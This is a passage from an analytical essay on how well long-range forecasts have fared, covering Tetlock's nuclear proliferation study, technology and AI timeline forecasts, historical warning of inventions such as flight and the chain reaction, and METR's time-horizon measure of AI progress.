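Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock, a psychologist, has collected experts' political forecasts since the 1980s. Most of his questions covered five years or less, but a few covered 25, and the last of these came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports how the forecasters did.

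Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four of the 1988 forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons. Of the 1997 forecasters, 11 specialized in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes or secession. The others in both groups were well-educated generalists.

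The table gives their average Brier scores. Tetlock and colleagues score only one of the two possible outcomes, so the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The last column shows the score a forecaster would get by giving every case the true base rate for the period. This is a demanding standard, because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | True base rate |
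|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists clearly did better than the generalists. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired the weapons and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so they were not just more alarmed. On borders, expertise made no difference, and everyone's accuracy fell faster with longer horizons than it did on nuclear weapons.

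*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measures how often the forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that did not, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%. The specialists scored 98% over five years and 97% over 25, while the generalists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, the equivalent score fell from 86% to 75% for both groups.

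Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in their own study. The samples were small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought a chance was 3% had to write zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. The specialists' success at spotting future nuclear powers rests on the only three countries that changed status, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of building a bomb over 25 years. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if it had, the specialists' lead grew slightly.

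Three political scientists published commentaries on why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that building a bomb is so technical that people who only follow the news will underestimate the difficulty. Daniel Treisman, as Tetlock and colleagues summarize him, argues that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everybody already knows them, and that border changes have too many different causes for it to help. He also says the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to forecast over the long range than the short range. Etel Solingen suspects that the generalists expected any threatened country that could build a bomb to build one. The forecasts partly support her, because the generalists gave Taiwan, Japan, South Korea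 and Saudi Arabia higher probabilities of building one than the specialists did, and none of those countries built one.

Poast also objects that a good theory makes conditional forecasts. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate, but because the condition was never met, nobody knows whether Mearsheimer was right. Forecasts of what AI will do if companies keep increasing their spending have the same weakness, since they can't be proved wrong if spending stops increasing.

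For unfamiliar futures, the choice of questions matters most. To give the forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues asked about things that change slowly and have partly understood causes, and they attribute whatever success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so the specialists knew the steps and the usual motives. Their results are good evidence that specialists can forecast a familiar process 25 years ahead, but hardly any evidence about changes without precedent.

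The 1997 group answered one question about a nearly unprecedented event, the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which has not happened since 1945. The nuclear specialists gave it an 11% chance over 25 years and the generalists 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. Because the comparison rests on a single event, an attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average error score of 0.85 and the generalists 0.73.

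### Forecasts of technology

In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "bingo" to "what were they thinking?" Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% had an average rating high enough to count as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

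Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser doubts the milder reading that "very likely" meant something like 65% to 90%, because of a second list in the same book. Kahn and Wiener gave the 25 "less likely" innovations on that list even odds "give or take a factor of five", or a probability of up to 83%, so they must have thought each innovation on the first list was more than 83% likely.

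Their record was much better in computers and communication, where Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts were correct. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that only method and time horizon clearly affected accuracy. They also noticed that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but their data could not explain why. These results are mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI, but businesses were already using computers in 1967, and predicting that a technology will spread is easier than predicting a new one.

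The largest study of long-range forecasts is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which Muehlhauser commissioned. Mullins's team took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and managed to check 435 of them, covering technology, population, the economy, energy and other subjects. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

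Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time. Those based on expert opinion succeeded only 16% of the time, though all except one came from the 1964 study with the "high-IQ machines". Some of that study's predictions were so odd that the checkers wondered if they had misread them. One was that soldiers would have light, portable rocket weapons by 1984, though American troops had carried bazookas in the Second World War. Fewer than one in five economic forecasts succeeded, the lowest rate for any subject.

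Mullins draws several conclusions that the figures do not support, including that every method beats guessing. Mullins puts the success rate of a random guess at 21%, and forecasts from expert opinion fell below it. The statistical test could show only that a method was clearly worse than guessing, not that it was better. The 21% estimate also depends on assumptions about the range of dates a guesser might choose. Muehlhauser does not find the estimate convincing, though he gives no reason.

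Mullins also concludes that long forecasts are no less accurate than shorter ones. Forecasts of ten years succeeded 34% of the time and those of more than 20 years 36% of the time, but the longer ones had a much wider margin for error. Mullins finds that forecasters are as likely to be late as early, but that comparison leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts because it includes only events that eventually happened.

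Military forecasts seem to have done far better. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti assessed predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how they define an accurate forecast. One likely reason is that military technology develops slowly. Kott explains in War on the Rocks that a major system commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic research. Someone writing in 1995 could therefore learn a lot about 2020 from what laboratories and defense ministries were already working on.

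| Study | Forecasts checked | Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | Several definitions | 76% or better |

These percentages are not comparable because the forecasts differed in difficulty and the checkers in strictness. None of them measures how often bold predictions come true.

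### The dispute over futurists

Strict grading matters even more when the forecaster is a popular writer. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting rapid technological progress, graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong to grade predictions for the same year gave him a little over 40%. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), gave him about 7%. They did not all grade the same predictions, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

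Luu was partly answering Karnofsky, who had written about futurists' track records on his blog, Cold Takes, earlier that year. Karnofsky wanted to test the common claim that people predict the distant future so badly that even an argument about it with no visible flaw deserves little trust. He paid the consultancy Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He considered Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's embarrassing, and thought the overall picture was "fine".

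Luu thought this grading far too lenient. When he checked famous futurists himself, most were right no more than about 10% of the time. He found much better records among people who knew one industry very well, such as the Microsoft executives whose internal memos came out in court.

Luu's stricter standard seems right for anyone who plans to act on the details of a prediction. Karnofsky needed to show only that people can say something useful about the world decades ahead, and a few clear successes on difficult questions are some evidence of that. But the predictions didn't come with probabilities, so neither of them could test calibration. Most of the writers whose predictions they judged were also trying to entertain, so their track record, good or bad, is weak evidence about how reliable someone who has spent a year on a single forecast would be.

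### Forecasts of AI

The early forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have passed were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), analyzed 95 predictions with dates. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether that was in the 1960s or the 2000s. The predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet arrived.

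If people always say "in about twenty years", the predicted date gets a year later every year, and the forecasters are probably not responding to evidence. Published forecasts are a skewed sample, however, because someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to publish a date. Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking a whole field. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research project AI Impacts have repeated the survey that Karnofsky relied on and found these median dates for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

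| Year of survey | Researchers | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The median date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years closer in one. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, so researchers were clearly responding to evidence this time. But if their median could move that far in a year, they had no firm basis for the old forecast and may not have one for the new one either. The wording of the question also still made a very large difference. When the 2023 survey asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the median answer was 2116.

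The researchers surveyed in 2016 also forecast when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. They expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023, about three years earlier. They expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots still could not do so then.

More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Their median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025.

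The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger test. It produced the estimates of human extinction that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts, most of them on particular risks. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could revise their answers at each stage. Some questions were about 2100, but many would resolve within a few years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's 2025 follow-up, covers these shorter-range questions. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what AI achieved by mid-2025.

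| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The olympiad is the hardest mathematics contest for high-school students. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The superforecasters' median date for this had been 2035 and the experts' 2030. Both groups were badly wrong, but the experts had given the result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had. A reader who began with no preference between the two groups on AI should now lean toward the experts. Multiplying the four ratios together would overstate the evidence, because one surprise,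 the rapid improvement of language models, lies behind all of them.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable power to be cheaper than it was, and more machines to be removing carbon dioxide from the air than there were. Their errors on AI therefore don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology, and just moving every date closer won't correct a forecast. Across all the questions that had come due, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

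Forecasters now expect human-level AI sooner than those surveyed a decade ago did, but still not very soon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its standing panel in April and May 2026. The question set a high bar: AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

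### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the tournament's organizers rewarded participants partly for predicting what the other participants would say. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard, but they can do well by knowing the consensus, even when it is wrong. The organizers also hoped that accuracy on the short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it did not, because participants who had done well by 2025 were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who had done badly.

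Tetlock's nuclear specialists are the best evidence that accuracy can last. They were ahead after five years and further ahead after 25. But they were forecasting a single subject, and the same knowledge about the same countries was useful throughout. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that covered one to six months. Most things stay as they are over a few months, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually score well. That habit may make forecasts less accurate over decades, or whenever a field starts to move quickly. The 2.3% forecast for the olympiad looks like an example. Tetlock and colleagues similarly worry that top forecasters may be adapted to ordinary events and more likely to be blindsided by extreme ones.

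They suggest replacing Brier's score with a logarithmic one for catastrophes. When an event happens, this score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it:

$$L=-\ln f$$

As with Brier's score, lower is better. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Because the logarithmic score penalizes the second forecaster heavily for nearly ruling the catastrophe out, it gives forecasters a much stronger reason to distinguish between very small probabilities. We would still need a catastrophe, or a great many near equivalents, to find out who was right.

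Sometimes the better forecasters make long-range forecasts much like everyone else's. In 1997, the nuclear specialists thought an attack with nuclear weapons within 10 or 25 years was less likely than the generalists did. But the two groups' average forecasts were almost the same for 50 years (29% for specialists and 30% for generalists) and for 100 years (40% and 42%).

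## Whether large changes have given visible warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that planners who can't get a useful forecast for 2060 will see a conclusive sign in time as the event gets closer. He argues that inventors often still think a great invention is decades away two or three years before they succeed, and that everyone else knows less than they do. His main examples are the airplane and the nuclear chain reaction.

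### The airplane

Wilbur Wright confessed in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wright said he had distrusted himself ever since, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. Yet in May 1900, before making the prediction, he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

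The 1901 remark came after a bad summer at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where the brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 small wings and found out why the calculations were wrong. By the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control, and it mainly lacked an engine and propellers. The driver, glider performance, had stopped improving when Wilbur made the remark, but it began improving again within months.

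Other people could have seen parts of this coming. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s, and in 1896 Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile near Washington. *The Wright Brothers*, an older history, credits both men with helping to give the brothers confidence. Newspapers focused more on the crashes. In October 1903, ten weeks before the Wrights flew, Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac, and the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

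Even then, most people didn't find out, partly because the Wrights hid their machine while they looked for buyers. According to a chronology by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *Scientific American* didn't declare until May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt" of the brothers' claims. The Wrights also misjudged their rivals. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from January 1908, Wilbur still held that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel eighteen months later, though it is debatable how independent his solution was.

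### The chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed because the nucleus repels them. The experiments used far more energy than they released, and no improvement in sight would have changed that.

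The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in *The Times*. He soon realized that neutrons, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before, would avoid the problem because nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would keep itself going. Szilard patented the idea in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work, and the ones he tried did not. For five years he understood the mechanism but had nothing to measure. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, and suggested withdrawing it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiments that showed uranium atoms splitting.

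Szilard later recalled that early in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky describes this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. That is a little harsh, because one successful chain reaction doesn't show that 10% was wrong, and Fermi immediately began working to find out whether it was possible.

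By March, he and Szilard had each found that a splitting uranium atom releases about two neutrons. From then on physicists had a driver to measure. They called it $k$, the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. When $k$ is below 1, one splitting leads to a total of

$$1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

before the reaction dies out. Fermi's first test arrangement of uranium and graphite, in 1941, gave a $k$ of about 0.87, or roughly eight splittings in all. At 0.99 the total is 100 and at 0.999 it is 1,000. Above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Fermi's team improved the materials and the layout, and on December 2, 1942, a pile of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court passed 1.

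The physicists tracked $k$, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, and expected a self-sustaining chain reaction months before they achieved one. Someone who knew only how much energy the piles gave off would have seen almost nothing until $k$ was within a few hundredths of 1. Wartime secrecy kept the public from learning of any of this until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

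### Inventions that seemed near

Yudkowsky picked cases in which the invention came early, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Suppose an invention has a 2% chance of arriving in any year, regardless of what has happened before. The average wait is then always fifty years, even in the year before the invention arrives. The invention will still come within two years about 4% of the time, so about one in 25 inventors who correctly say "fifty years" will look as foolish as Wilbur Wright, and people will quote that one.

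Many people have also thought an invention was near when it was not. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control nuclear fusion within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion by heating its fuel. Within months his scientists traced the evidence to another cause, and nobody sells electricity from fusion even today.

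Fusion is an awkward case for Karnofsky, because it had a regular driver and a known threshold. For a reactor to produce more energy than it consumes, the product of the fuel's density, its temperature and the time the machine holds in its heat has to reach a certain level. That product rose more than a thousandfold between about 1970 and the late 1990s, and extending the trend would have suggested power stations soon afterwards. Then progress slowed sharply, because the next step required an enormous and expensive machine, ITER in France, which is not due to run on full-power fuel until 2039. In 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet by firing 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

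Spaceflight and aviation are similar cases. In 1969, soon after the first Moon landing, a US government task group proposed landing people on Mars in the 1980s. The speed record for jet aircraft has stood since 1976. In both fields the trend was real, steep and visible, but it ended when governments no longer wanted to pay for the next step.

### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looked for a base rate of sudden progress. The researchers searched for inventions that might have caused such progress and asked the public for more examples. They then collected historical data on related measures, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, which gave them 38 trends in 21 areas.

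They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 is a hundred years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They also judged whether each jump was clearly outside the earlier trend, since noisy or patchy data can produce apparent jumps by accident.

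| Type of jump | Trends with at least one | Trends with none |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 18 |
| At least 10 years, clearly outside the trend | 16 | 22 |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 23 |
| At least 100 years, clearly outside the trend | 12 | 26 |

Nearly half the trends AI Impacts studied had no jump at all, and about two-thirds had no large, clear one. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound for similar technologies because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. On average, a trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, or about a 1.5% chance over 15 years. That average includes many slow early centuries, so the chance may be higher for a fast-moving field.

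A sudden jump can also be foreseeable. Grace (2020) explains that the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, so the record then rose by all those years of improvement at once. The jump from intercontinental missiles was even easier to foresee. An unpowered projectile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so anyone who saw the range of rockets growing could have worked out that the record would jump when they could reach across one.

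Nuclear weapons were the hardest to foresee. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the history of explosives, but there was warning of it in the physics journals of 1939.

Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on which curve the researcher extends. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that bent upward more sharply. Jumps also do not show which inventions mattered most. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, while penicillin caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that the researchers checked. They also found no jumps in their two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition.

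### What people now measure in AI

In 2021 Karnofsky expected experts to fiercely debate any measure of AI capability. Two organizations have since published measures that many forecasters use, and people do debate them fiercely.

METR's measure is the time horizon, which it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled programmers to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model, which in simple form is

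$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long a task takes a person, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

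METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon has recently been doubling about every four months. But METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the newest models fail so few of its tasks. Once a model can complete nearly all of a test's tasks, the test can't measure how much more the model can do. This happens to most tests of AI, and Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach top scores on leading tests within two years.

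METR responded by adding much longer tasks and some with no clear right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

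Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts results from many tests on one scale by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's capability. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with growth of roughly 15 points a year since 2024. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% reliability. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months, so the two measures agree. But they share some of the same models and kinds of task, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

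The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Early in the trend, models' horizons could therefore grow from three minutes to thirty with little real improvement, while growing from thirty minutes to five hours took much more.

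### Better tests and ordinary work

These trends are visible and regular, but it isn't clear that they lead to a transformation. Yudkowsky noted that the first impressive things machines do tend to be those that turn out to be easier than people thought, as with chess. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train AI on such tasks by trial and error, so we should expect the fastest progress on them. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

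Naam compares the tests with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work on their own research. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the test trend a poor guide to when AI will be able to do research.

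METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research, which suggests that large changes do not always give visible warning. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The acceleration is hard to see in public models and becomes clear only when the company's unreleased ones are included. However, Anthropic had parts of the evidence redacted. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

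Economic data can show whether a transformation has happened, but they give poor warning of one. A sceptic could still prefer them to tests. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* defines transformative AI by its effect on productivity growth, on the grounds that the tasks in a test may not be the ones that matter. But in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, long after offices had filled with computers.

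### Smooth causes and sudden abilities

An ability can seem to appear suddenly even when its cause improves steadily. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^n$.

| Chance of getting each step right | Completes 10 steps | Completes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
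| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who tested only the 100-step task would see the AI fail almost every time until it got about 95% of steps right, and then see its success rate rise very quickly. Real tasks are more forgiving, because a worker who notices a mistake can fix it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists many abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while a version about one-thirteenth its size did so less than 10% of the time. If abilities really appear like this, nobody can study the current model to learn what the next one will do.

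Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

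They are probably right about many of the cases, but not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some tests on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The scoring explanation also matters less to a user than to a forecaster. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the ability does arrive suddenly for the person who needs the answer.

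If a smooth measure underlies a large change, a forecaster can extend it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. But it had to choose the problems and the measure first. Nobody can forecast an AI scientist in the same way, because nobody knows which small skills research depends on or how reliable each must be.

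### How much notice to expect

The historical cases suggest that people learn a change is possible long before they learn when it will happen. The table gives rough years for when there was good evidence that something could work, when someone did it, and when the public found out.

| Case | Good evidence | First success | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1891, Lilienthal's first glides | 1903 | 1908 |
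| Chain reaction | 1939, spare neutrons from uranium | 1942 | 1945 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1942, the German V-2 rocket | 1957 | 1957 |
| Fusion power | 1952, the first hydrogen bomb | Not yet | Not yet |

In the three successes, a well-informed person had between three and fifteen years to prepare. In 1952, the same kind of evidence would have led her to prepare for fusion power more than seventy years too early. Even in the successes, she could have narrowed down the date only near the end, and only with access to the Wrights' gliders or Fermi's measurements. People who relied on newspapers got no warning of the airplane or the chain reaction.

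For AI, even people who accept METR's trend can infer very different amounts of warning from it. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, requires seven more doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take a little over two years from spring 2026. If real research lags behind the tests by a factor of 33, five more doublings are needed, which brings the total to four years. If the doubling time also returns to seven months, roughly its average before the recent acceleration, the total is seven years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts some slowdown of this kind in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on trial-and-error training.

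A planner should therefore be ready for AI that can do a year's research work unaided in as little as two years, without assuming it will come that soon. She also shouldn't rely on public information to see it coming. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if the change comes in the late 2020s, and they want AI companies to track how much of their own research AI is doing. That measure may be AI's closest equivalent to Fermi's $k$, but for now the companies decide how much of it to disclose.

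## Why people ignore possibilities they have never seen

Even if AI companies disclosed everything they measure, planners might not act on it. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues finished their review, *High Stakes Decision Making* (2001), four weeks after the September 11 attacks. They point out that terrorists had already attacked the World Trade Center in 1993, and that there was ample information that known terrorists were taking pilot training. Before a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, firms in the industry thought such an accident too unlikely to consider.

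Psychologists have several explanations for this neglect. People may treat a small chance as zero, learn from too few cases, underestimate how fast something is growing, or wait for someone else to react first. Officials may also have career reasons to stay quiet. Some of these explanations fit advanced AI much better than others.

### Rounding small chances to zero

In *Insurance for low-probability hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The chance of the loss ranged from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1%, where the expected loss is 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%, bids split the same way and stayed split through 50 rounds. Fifty rounds give only about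 a 40% chance of even one loss, so bidders could learn little from experience.

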